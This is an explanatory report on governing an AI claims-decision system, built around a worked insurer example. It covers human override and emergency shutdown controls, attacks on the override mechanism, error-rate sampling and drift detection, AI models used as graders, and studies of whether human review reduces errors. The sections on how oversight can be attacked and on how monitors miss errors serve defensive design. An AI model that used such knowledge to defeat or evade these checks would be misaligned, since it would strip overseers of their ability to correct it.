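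How fast a shutdown needs to be depends on how fast the system acts. If the insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a month, spread evenly around the clock, it decides one about every four minutes and would rarely decide another during a 35-second shutdown delay. If it instead processes each day's 330 or so claims in a single half-minute run, a 35-second delay could be too long to stop any of them.

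Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wants companies to be able to stop any advanced model they use. He made the case on X in October, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). Nadella argues that companies should treat models as insider risks, as they already do powerful employees, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even without bad intentions. Companies establish insiders' identities, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella would apply the same measures to models through controls outside the model, and would always let an authorised person pause or shut one down mid-task.

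The comparison with employees suits the security catalogues, which already have controls against insiders, and extends their usual concern with malice to ordinary mistakes. But a manager who finds that an employee wrongly refused a claim will normally change the decision and let the employee keep working. With only an emergency brake, the insurer could suspend its system but not correct the system's decisions.

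Some of Nadella's other principles would help a handler correct a model's decisions. He wants every meaningful action by a model to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and a handler would need such a record to find the decisions she should reverse. He also wants models to show their reasoning, but warns that nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. The reason a model gives for a refusal may not be the real one, so a handler needs the claim documents as well as the model's explanation.

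### A model control for the insurer

The control below has seven parts, each with a criterion that an auditor could mark as pass or fail. The figures are illustrative, and a hospital or a bank would need different ones.

| Part | Requirement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | Every shift has a named claims handler and deputy who can override decisions, and a duty manager who can stop the system. | For 20 dates and times that the auditor picks, the rota names trained people who were at work. |
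| Authority | A handler can reject, replace or reverse any decision without a manager's permission. The duty manager can stop the system alone. | Each of these actions works separately on test claims, using ordinary staff accounts. No pay rule or target penalises overrides. |
| Information shown | The handler sees the claim, the evidence, the policy wording, the system's decision and its known weaknesses. | For 20 sample claims, a handler can reach her own decision from the screen before the system's decision appears. |
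| Time limit | The system holds every refusal until a handler approves it. After two working days, an unapproved refusal goes to a senior handler. The system stops within one minute of an order. | In the past quarter, no refusal went out without approval, every late one reached a senior handler, and every stop took less than a minute. |
| Fallback process | Handlers decide claims by hand while the system is off, starting with urgent ones. | In the latest drill, handlers decided every urgent claim on the day it arrived. |
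| Log of overrides | The insurer records who overrode which decision, when, why and with what result. | For 20 overrides that the auditor finds in claim files, the log is complete. Handlers cannot edit it. |
| Regular drill | Every three months, staff practise correcting one wrong decision, reversing a large batch, and stopping the system after its automatic shutdown has failed. | Staff met every time limit, or the insurer fixed the fault and passed a repeat drill within a month. |

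The test of authority checks each power separately, as Driouich and colleagues do. A handler might be able to reject a refusal before the letter goes out but not afterwards, because the software then locks the file. The rule on pay and targets addresses fitting intentions, the condition that Article 14 mostly leaves out.

The information criterion tests whether the screen shows enough for a handler to decide a claim without the system's help. A screen can pass this test and the handler may still miss errors on an ordinary afternoon with 80 files left to review.

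Fallback is likely to be the most expensive part. The insurer's 10,000 claims a month come to about 480 per working day. If one person can decide 20 a day by hand, the insurer needs 24 people to keep up. If it had cut its claims staff to five, they could handle only 100 claims a day, and the manager would be reluctant to stop the system even when she should. The criterion therefore covers only urgent claims, which a small team may be able to manage for a few days.

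The drill includes a batch because a single fault can affect many decisions. If the system misread an exclusion in the insurer's flood policies and refused 400 valid claims, one person would need 40 hours to reverse them individually, at six minutes each. Staff need a way to find every decision with the same fault and reverse them together, and they should practise it before the next flood.

The log shows how often handlers override the system, which is different from how often the system is wrong. An almost empty log may mean that the system is making few mistakes or that the handlers are approving everything.

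### Actions that nobody can reverse

One objection to human override is that it often comes too late to be of much use. Once the insurer has sent a payment, it can reverse the decision and ask for the money back, but the claimant may have spent it.

The objection is correct about reversal, so the insurer has to put the override before these actions. The model control already does this for refusals. The insurer can reverse a refusal by sending a second letter, but by then the claimant may have spent the winter under a leaking roof or given up on the claim. When the insurer decides which actions need approval, it should consider their effects on people as well as whether the software can undo them.

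Approval takes staff time. If the system refuses one claim in five, handlers have to review about 95 refusals per working day. At six minutes each, that is nine and a half hours of work, slightly more than one full-time job. Reviewing all 480 daily decisions would take 48 hours, or six full-time jobs, and would use up much of what the insurer saves through automation. The insurer could instead require approval only for refusals and large payments. For medium-sized payments, a one-day delay would give staff time to cancel a mistake before the money leaves.

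Waiting for approval can also do harm. Under the guidance on AC-3(2), organisations should consider the risks of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A family whose home has flooded may need money for a hotel the same night, and could be left without a room if a handler must approve every payment first.

The insurer therefore has to decide what happens when nobody responds in time. It could release an emergency payment of €300 after an hour, because a mistaken payment would harm it less than a night without shelter would harm the family. If the decision is a refusal, it should keep holding the letter. OpenAI made a similar choice in its 30-minute rule for research models, where an unnecessary pause wastes some working time but an unchecked model could do serious damage.

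Some systems act too fast for approval or a delay to be practical. The organisation then has to limit in advance what the system may do alone, for example by capping each payment and the day's total. These caps limit how much the insurer can lose before a person steps in, though they do not prevent wrong payments.

### Attacks on the override itself

An override control gives certain people and software the power to change or stop thousands of decisions, and an attacker may want that power. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight creates a new attack surface, meaning more points at which someone could attack an AI operation. They treated oversight as an IT application and applied threat modelling, a standard method for finding weaknesses. They mapped how information flows between the AI system, its users, the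 overseers, the overseers' software, their managers and an outside advisory board, then looked for threats to oversight and possible countermeasures.

Attackers could target the people as well as the software. Ditz and colleagues consider deception, bribery and coercion alongside technical attacks, which could cause any of the four conditions for effective oversight to fail. A handler who receives false information cannot judge a decision properly, and one under threat no longer controls her actions. Most of the countermeasures are familiar from information security, including encryption, intrusion detection, simulated attacks and staff training. The analysis is theoretical, so it identifies where attacks are possible but not how common they are.

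The existing security catalogues therefore help protect an override, even though they do not require one. The insurer can use AC-5 to keep handlers from administering the log of their own overrides, and AC-6, least privilege, to restrict the stop command to duty managers. If stopping the system required dual authorisation, a single bribed or deceived manager could not halt all claims, but an urgent stop might have to wait for an absent colleague. The insurer could let one person stop the system and require two people to restart it or to change who has override powers.

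The insurer also has to decide what the claims system should do if an attacker disables the override tools. If the system keeps running, nobody can correct it. If it stops, as OpenAI's research jobs do when Control Room fails, the attacker has interrupted the insurer's work. An insurer with a tested fallback process can let the system stop, because its handlers can still decide the urgent claims by hand.

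## What would a control on error rates have to require?

A control on error rates would require an organisation to check a sample of its AI system's decisions against the correct answers at set intervals, and to act if too many are wrong. The monitoring controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 are meant to detect attacks and unusual behaviour, and a wrong decision is often neither. The error rate is easy to calculate, but small samples give imprecise estimates, and identifying wrong decisions takes a lot of skilled work.

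### Why security monitoring does not measure correctness

Under the ISO/IEC 27002 guidance for control 8.16, organisations look for departures from a baseline of normal behaviour, such as a system's usual load at peak times and each user's usual login times. A model that has been wrong since its first day does not trigger the control, because its errors are part of that baseline.

SP 800-53 is more specific about what to look for. Under SI-4 (system monitoring), NIST requires organisations to detect attacks, signs of possible attacks, and unauthorised connections or use. Its examples of anomalies include large file transfers and attempts to reach information from unexpected locations. Organisations can also track types of transaction that interest them, so the insurer could track how many refusals the system issued each day. It might notice a sudden jump, but it would not learn how many refusals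 were wrong.

Continuous monitoring (CA-7) could in principle cover errors, because NIST lets each organisation choose its own "system-level metrics". The insurer could choose "share of claims decided wrongly", and the control would then require it to set a monitoring frequency, analyse the results, respond to them, and report to named roles. However, the control exists to keep managers aware of security and privacy, so the insurer could equally choose the number of unpatched servers.

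A more recent NIST paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers to divide the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories. It separates security monitoring, which covers attacks and misuse, from functionality monitoring, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. A count of wrong claims decisions belongs under functionality. The paper lists unsolved problems but does not prescribe a method, and workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against.

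### The closest existing controls

Output filtering (SI-15) requires organisations to validate the output of chosen programs so that it is "consistent with the expected content". Although a correct decision could count as expected content, NIST's discussion of the control is about attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone slips database commands into an input field and the program returns information it shouldn't. The filter detects the extraneous content, stops the program from displaying it, and alerts the monitoring tools. At the insurer, it could block a refusal letter that contained other customers' bank details, but it would let through a well-formed letter refusing a valid claim, because refusals are among the outputs the insurer expects.

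SI-18 covers only the accuracy of personal information. Organisations must check this information at a frequency they choose, and correct or delete whatever is inaccurate or outdated. NIST warns that inaccurate information can lead to inappropriate decisions and the denial of benefits. The control therefore protects a claimant whose file has the wrong address or date of birth, but does little for one whose file is accurate and whose claim the system refused by misapplying the policy. The checks that NIST describes, such as validating addresses as staff enter them, would not show whether a refusal was right, although an insurer could argue that the refusal itself becomes personal information it has to check.

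SOC 2 comes closer than either catalogue. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is compulsory, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity means that a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so that the company meets its objectives. The institute's explanation includes whether a system achieves its purpose and works without error, so processing integrity is much broader than integrity in ISO/IEC 27000.

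The limitation is that the company writes the specifications. If the insurer specifies that the system will decide at least 95% of claims in line with the policy wording, the accountant has to look for evidence of that. If it specifies only that the system will process every claim within a day and record the result, a wrong refusal meets the specification. A client who receives a SOC 2 report has to check whether it covers processing integrity and, if so, what the company specified.

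### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. One of these requirements is an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider could hardly comply without measuring errors in some way. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation.

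Article 72 does not define an error, set a sample size or limit the error rate. It also places the main duty on the provider, although the evidence is usually in the deployer's files. A software firm that sells a claims model cannot tell which refusals were wrong unless its customers check some and report back. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system and inform the provider where relevant, but the Act does not require them to check a sample of its decisions.

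The insurer in the example may not even have these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and does not mention claims. A system that decides claims for flooded homes would probably fall outside it.

### What the control has to specify

An error rate means little until the organisation has decided what to count and how to count it. The rules below are illustrative, like those for the override control.

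| What to specify | Rule at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Every figure names the model version, its instructions, the policy documents it uses and the dates. |
| Unit | One claim, as the system decided it, before a handler changes anything. |
| Criterion of error | The decision to pay or refuse conflicts with the policy wording. Clumsy wording in a letter does not count. |
| Ground truth | Two experienced handlers decide each sampled claim separately, without seeing the system's decision. A third settles disagreements. |
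| Direction of error | The insurer reports wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. |
| Sampling plan | Each month, software picks 300 claims at random, then 140 extra refusals. |
| Subgroups | The insurer reports separate figures for each type of claim and each language, with extra samples for small groups. |
| Threshold | Over a year, the whole 95% interval for the error rate lies below 5%. An alarm for sudden changes goes off at 23 errors in one month's 300 claims, or 54 in three months' 900. |
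| Action | After an alarm, handlers check 300 more claims within a week. If these confirm the rise, handlers approve every decision until the insurer has fixed the fault. |

The unit matters because an organisation can lower its error rate by counting smaller units. If each claim covers three damaged items, the system makes 30,000 item decisions a month. If 400 claims each contain one wrong item decision, the error rate is 4% of claims but 1.3% of items.

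The choice of criterion can change a rate even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of their answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. A company could therefore quote whichever figure suited its interests.

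A test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 raised a similar problem. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The insurer could likewise count a wrongly refused roof repair separately from a wrongly refused €20 taxi fare.

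In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a much higher figure, from a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. The chatbots may have improved by October, but the September figure also included incomplete answers. Without a fixed criterion for what counts as an error, nobody can tell how much of the difference is improvement.

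An error rate also has to come with the name of the system it describes. Bot Mutiny reports that in the October test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one answer in three, compared with one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both companies disputed parts of the findings. The researchers treated three Google products as separate chatbots, and the insurer should likewise keep separate figures for different versions or settings of its model.

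An error rate describes only the systems that were tested, however large the sample. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the project had collected 151,872 answers by late October, but they describe only the seven chatbots that the researchers tested. The same limit applies to a vendor's error rate. The vendor may have tested the model with different instructions and another company's policy wording, so the insurer's own rate could be much higher or lower.

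### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

Suppose the insurer's system refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims, and its 400 errors consist of 300 wrong refusals and 100 wrong payments.

| | System refused | System paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers the claim | 300 (wrong) | 7,900 | 8,200 |
| Policy excludes the claim | 1,700 | 100 (wrong) | 1,800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

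If the system's task is to pick out claims to refuse, a wrong refusal is a false positive and a wrong payment is a false negative. The overall error rate is 4% (400 of 10,000), but 15% of refusals are wrong (300 of 2,000). The system refuses 3.7% of valid claims (300 of 8,200) and pays 5.6% of excluded ones (100 of 1,800). All four figures are correct, so the control has to specify the denominator as well as the error.

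A single error rate can also stay the same while the harm grows. If a new version of the model made 390 wrong refusals and 10 wrong payments, the rate would still be 4%. The insurer would save money, and 90 more customers a month would go without money they were owed.

Measuring the rate of wrong refusals takes a larger sample of refusals. A random sample of 300 claims contains only about 60 refusals, of which about nine would be wrong. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 26%. With the 140 extra refusals in the sampling plan, the insurer would expect to find 30 wrong refusals in 200, which narrows the range to 11% to 21%.

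The insurer must leave the extra refusals out of the overall rate. If it pooled all 440 claims, it would find about 33 errors, or 7.5%, which would overstate the overall rate because it deliberately sampled extra refusals, the decisions that are most often wrong.

Small subgroups cause the same problem. Gardner reports large gaps between the chatbots' answers to questions in English and in Spanish, which an average over both languages would not show. If 5% of the insurer's claims are in a second language, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Two errors in 15 is a rate of 13%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. The insurer would need to sample more of these claims, or combine several months of samples, to tell whether those customers get worse decisions.

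### How many claims to check

In the monthly sample of 300, suppose that the handlers find 12 errors. The observed rate is 4%, but another 300 claims from the same month might contain 8 errors or 17. A confidence interval shows how much the result could be due to chance. Statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval for error rates. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of claims checked, its two ends are

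(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 300, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. Over many samples, intervals calculated like this contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For the insurer, the range is between 230 and 690 wrong decisions a month.

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval here, 1.8% to 6.2%. But when the handlers find no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 300 correct decisions proved that the system never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval in that case runs from 0% to about 1.3%.

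The threshold has to apply to the interval as well as the observed rate. If a 5% limit applied only to the observed rate, the insurer could report its 4% as a pass, although the true rate could be 6.9%. To bring the top of the interval down to 5%, it would have to check about 1,800 claims and find no more than 4% of them wrong. The control allows a year for this. If 4% of the year's 3,600 sampled claims are wrong, the interval runs from 3.4% to 4.7%, and the insurer passes.

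Lower limits on error rates require large samples. Suppose a client demands an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, and allows no errors in the test. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* sampled decisions all being correct would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. This first falls below 5% when *n* is 299, so the test would need at least 299 decisions.

This test protects the client but fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only if all 299 sampled decisions are right. The chance of that is 0.995 to the power of 299, or about 22%. If the client allows one error, the insurer has to check 473 claims to offer the same protection, and the good system passes about 32% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors is therefore fairer to the supplier but costs more.

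An insurer could also abuse the test by repeating it until the system passes. A system that is wrong 1% of the time passes about one attempt in 20. The control must therefore require the insurer to record every test, including those the system failed.

### Detecting drift

An error rate goes out of date as conditions change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, lists several causes of drift, including changes in a system's inputs, worn sensors and models that keep learning after release. It calls on organisations to retest systems periodically or after particular events. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI, treats changes over time as a separate risk from reliability in standard cases.

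Factories have used control charts to detect this kind of change since the 1920s. The insurer would plot its error rate each month and investigate any point above a limit. With a normal rate of 4% and 300 claims a month, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300), or 1.13 percentage points. The usual limit is three standard deviations above normal, which is about 7.4%, so the insurer would investigate if it found 23 errors or more. If nothing has changed, this limit causes a false alarm in about one month in 400.

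But the chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true rate rose to 6%, the handlers would find 18 errors in an average month, and 23 or more in only about one month in seven, so the insurer would take about seven months on average to notice. By then the system would have made about 1,400 more wrong decisions than at the old rate.

The insurer can lower the limit, combine several months or check more claims.

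| Sample | Limit | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 4% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 claims, three standard deviations | 7.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 300 claims, two standard deviations | 6.3% | 3% | 44% |
| 900 claims over three months, three standard deviations | 6.0% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 1,200 claims in one month, three standard deviations | 5.7% | 0.2% | 66% |

The lower limit adds no work at first, but causes a false alarm roughly every two and a half years. Combining three months of results also adds no work, but the chance of detecting the rise reaches 52% only when all three months come after it. The insurer should therefore keep the monthly limit too, in case the rate suddenly jumps to 12%.

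A chart also shows only departures from the normal error rate. If the system was wrong 4% of the time from the start, the points will stay below the limit for years, whether or not 4% is acceptable. This is why the insurer's control has a separate threshold of 5% for the year.

When the insurer knows the date of a change in advance, it doesn't need to wait for the chart to show the effect. Before installing a new version of the model, it can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past claims and have handlers judge only the claims on which the versions disagree. Since the choice is to pay or refuse, exactly one version is right on each of these claims. If the versions disagree on 150 claims, and the new one is right on 90 and the old one on 60, the new version makes 30 fewer errors in 3,000 claims, an improvement of one percentage point. These checks don't show how many claims both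 versions got wrong.

The control must also specify the response to an alarm. Rao and colleagues report that participants at the NIST workshops wanted thresholds that trigger a correction or review, but that some found it unclear what to do when monitoring detected an anomaly. Under its rule, the insurer first takes another sample, because the apparent rise in errors may be due to chance. If the rise is real, the insurer returns the decisions to people, which is possible only if it has kept enough trained handlers.

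### When the right answer is late or missing

All these calculations depend on knowing which decisions were wrong. Rao and colleagues quote earlier researchers, who found that the correct answers for systems in use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If two handlers each spend 15 minutes checking every one of the 440 sampled claims, the work takes 220 hours a month, well over one full-time job.

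An insurer might try to save this money by counting successful appeals. If a third of the 300 wrongly refused customers appeal and win, and nobody complains about a payment they should not have received, the insurer would count 100 errors, giving an apparent error rate of 1% instead of 4%. It could lower the figure further by making appeals harder. Participants in the NIST workshops noticed a similar bias in pop-up surveys, which unhappy users answer but most users ignore.

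Some claims have no clear answer for months, because a surveyor has to visit or a court has to interpret the policy. Leaving them out could bias the result, since the system is probably wrong most often on difficult claims. Suppose the 300 sampled claims include 12 known errors and 20 unresolved cases. The sample's error rate is 4% if the system was right about all 20, and 10.7% if it was wrong about all of them. The insurer should report both figures at first, then revise them as the cases close.

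Handlers also make mistakes and disagree. If two careful handlers reach different decisions on 5% of claims, the insurer cannot honestly report that the system's error rate is 0.5%, because the measured rate depends largely on whose judgement it was checked against. The insurer should publish the rate of disagreement beside the error rate. Where handlers disagree because the policy wording is ambiguous, the insurer should rewrite the policy.

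### AI models as graders

A cheaper option is to have another AI model grade the decisions. It could check all 10,000 claims overnight, so small samples and rare subgroups would no longer be a problem. But the grader makes its own errors, and these do not average out as the sample grows.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of the wrong decisions but also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. It then catches 320 of the 400 errors and marks 480 of the 9,600 correct decisions as wrong. The apparent error rate is 8%, twice the true rate. Most of the decisions it marks as wrong are actually correct, because the system makes far more correct decisions than wrong ones.

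The insurer can correct for this if it knows the grader's detection rate and false-alarm rate. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the apparent error rate, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Here, (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true rate of 0.04. Handlers must grade a sample themselves to measure the two rates, and must do so again whenever the grader, the claims system or the mix of claims changes. If the true error rate were still 4% but the false-alarm rate were 6%, an insurer that still used 5% would get a corrected error rate of more than 5%.

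A grading model may also make the same mistakes as the system it grades. If both misread the same flood exclusion, the grader will approve the wrong refusals, and the monitoring will record them as correct decisions. Using a model from a different developer may reduce this risk, but both developers may have trained on similar text. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how human grading should be combined with grading by models, and their report leaves the question open.

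The safest use of a grader is to direct people's attention. In the example, 320 of the 800 marked decisions are wrong (40%), compared with 80 of the 9,200 unmarked ones (0.9%). Handlers who review the marked decisions will find errors much faster than they would in a random sample. They still need to check some unmarked decisions at random so that the insurer can learn about errors the grader missed.

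### A company that measured usage

An organisation can set up monitoring for an AI system without measuring the system's errors, as the logistics company TVS Supply Chain Solutions shows. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's AI assistant, which answers employees' questions from internal documents and computer code. TVS already had an information security management system based on ISO/IEC 27001. When it compared its existing systems with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, it found that monitoring and measurement needed work.

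TVS built a monitoring system that records the number of messages and users, the average response time, and the number of messages per session. From March to June 2025, employees sent more than 500 prompts in the first two months and more than 250 in the next two. The average response time rose to 46 seconds on some dates. None of these figures shows whether the answers were right. Employees may have used the assistant less because it gave wrong answers, or because it had already answered their questions.

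TVS also interviewed 24 members of its IT department. Sixteen said the assistant helped them find information, and 13 said it did not give enough technical detail. These comments are useful to the developers, but an employee who believed a wrong answer could not have reported it as an error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point and suggest that measures of performance and safety could follow, including a channel for reporting quality problems.

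It is tempting to rely on usage figures because software collects them automatically. Participants in the NIST workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good, and named it as an obstacle to good monitoring. TVS already had the records it needed to estimate an error rate, because the assistant saves each question and answer and shows its sources. Employees who knew the subject could have checked 100 answers against the source documents. If eight had been wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would have run from about 4% to 15%.

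## Does human review lower the error rate?

Once the insurer knows how often its system is wrong, it may want claims handlers to review the decisions and overrule the bad ones. This lowers the error rate only if the handlers correct more errors than they introduce. In experiments, people often introduce more errors than they correct, mainly on tasks where the AI system is more accurate than they are. Review works better when reviewers have information that the system lacks, or when they check only the decisions most likely to be wrong.

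### The break-even point

The insurer's system makes 400 errors in 10,000 claims. Suppose that handlers review every decision and catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 160. They also wrongly overrule 3% of the 9,600 correct decisions, which adds 288 errors, so the total rises from 400 to 448. At six minutes a claim, the review takes 1,000 hours of work in a month.

To break even, the handlers could spoil no more decisions than the 240 they correct, and 240 is 2.5% of 9,600. More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overrule. Review lowers the error rate only when

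w < ce / (1 − e)

The limit on wrongful overrides is strict because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, and it gets stricter as the system improves. If a new version of the model is wrong only 1% of the time and handlers still catch 60% of its errors, they must keep wrongful overrides below 0.6%. They would probably catch less than 60%, because human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out.

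The extra errors also fall mostly on customers. Before the review, the system wrongly refused 300 claims and wrongly paid 100. If the handlers are equally good at reviewing refusals and payments, wrong payments fall to 91 but wrong refusals rise to 357. Refusals rise because most of the system's correct decisions are payments, and a handler who overrules a correct payment creates a wrong refusal.

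The insurer does much better when handlers review only the refusals, as they do under the model override control. Since 300 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong, the break-even point for wrongful overrides is 10.6%. Handlers with the same skill as before correct 180 wrong refusals and wrongly overturn 51 of the 1,700 correct ones. Total errors fall from 400 to 271, and the work takes 200 hours instead of 1,000. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, likewise argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

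### When the system is better than the reviewer

When a decision has only two options, such as pay or refuse, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. At the insurer, 240 of 528 (45%) are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this rule. If the AI system is more accurate than the person, and the person accepts its output whenever the two agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if most overrides are right.

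They also collected results from seven medical studies. In each, doctors recorded their own diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The figures below are calculated from their counts.

| Task | Accuracy alone: doctors / AI | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% / 80% | 306 | 66% | 20% | 352 |
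| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% / 70% | 252 | 29% | 17% | 282 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% / 83% | 852 | 49% | 16% | 1,140 |
| Small bowel inflammation | 78% / 81% | 860 | 39% | 10% | 881 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% / 78% | 64 | 86% | 11% | 34 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% / 80% | 869 | 63% | 10% | 683 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% / 73% | 2,865 | 42% | 5% | 2,090 |

Review added errors in all four tasks where the AI system was more accurate than the doctors, and removed errors in the three where it was less accurate. Doctors who read knee scans caught two thirds of the system's errors but overruled a fifth of its correct outputs, so their review added errors overall. Doctors who assessed colorectal lesions caught 42% of the errors and seldom overruled a correct output, so their review removed 775 errors overall. The X-ray result is less certain because it comes from seven doctors and twelve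 images. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, whose errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

In the four tasks where review did harm, stubbornness was a larger problem than automation bias, the focus of much of the worry about human review. With the knee scans, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis against the system's correct one 238 times and gave up a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one 21 times.

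A much larger body of research supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, shows why. Combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). These averages cover speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, with only small checks by the researchers.

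Lie detection is an extreme case because people are known to be bad at it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had the final say over a model that was right 90% of the time, but their decisions were right only 76% of the time.

Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. An insurer might therefore find that a few of its handlers make nearly all the useful overrides.

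*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which risk scores did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate. That result isn't a reason for courts to replace judges with algorithms, because the researchers estimated that the scores alone, or a language model alone, would have done worse than the judge. Whether a person or an algorithm does better depends on the court and the algorithm, so an organisation has to measure both.

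### Which errors people miss

Early experiments showed that wrong suggestions can strongly mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

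Recent results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 mistakes and introducing 38 new ones. Wrong switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

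How many errors people catch depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that didn't fit the definitions in their instructions, although those definitions appeared on every screen.

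Wrong refusals are often of this last kind, because a handler has to apply the policy wording to recognise them. If the insurer's handlers caught 31% of the 400 errors, the break-even point for wrongful overrides would drop from 2.5% to 1.3%.

Beck and colleagues also found that participants rejected fewer figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy hardly changed. An insurer that demands a long justification for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides, both right and wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

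In face recognition, human reviewers can add errors by overriding correct matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 people without special training. The reviewers recognised 79% to 91% of the false matches as different people, but they accepted only 67% of the true matches. The pairs were deliberately difficult and three-quarters were false, which may have made people too ready to answer "different". Even so, at a border gate where nearly all matches are true, reviewers who rejected a third of the true matches would cause many more errors than they prevented.

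The reviewers found false matches harder to spot when they came from stricter security settings, where the system makes fewer errors but the faces look more alike. Their results also varied across four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. An insurer choosing between two models should therefore test how well its own handlers catch each model's errors.

Review is a weak safeguard against discrimination too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions. More recently, 528 people who screened job applicants mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. In an experiment that EU Policy Lab (2025)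 describes, personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from an AI system designed to be fair as from one that was not.

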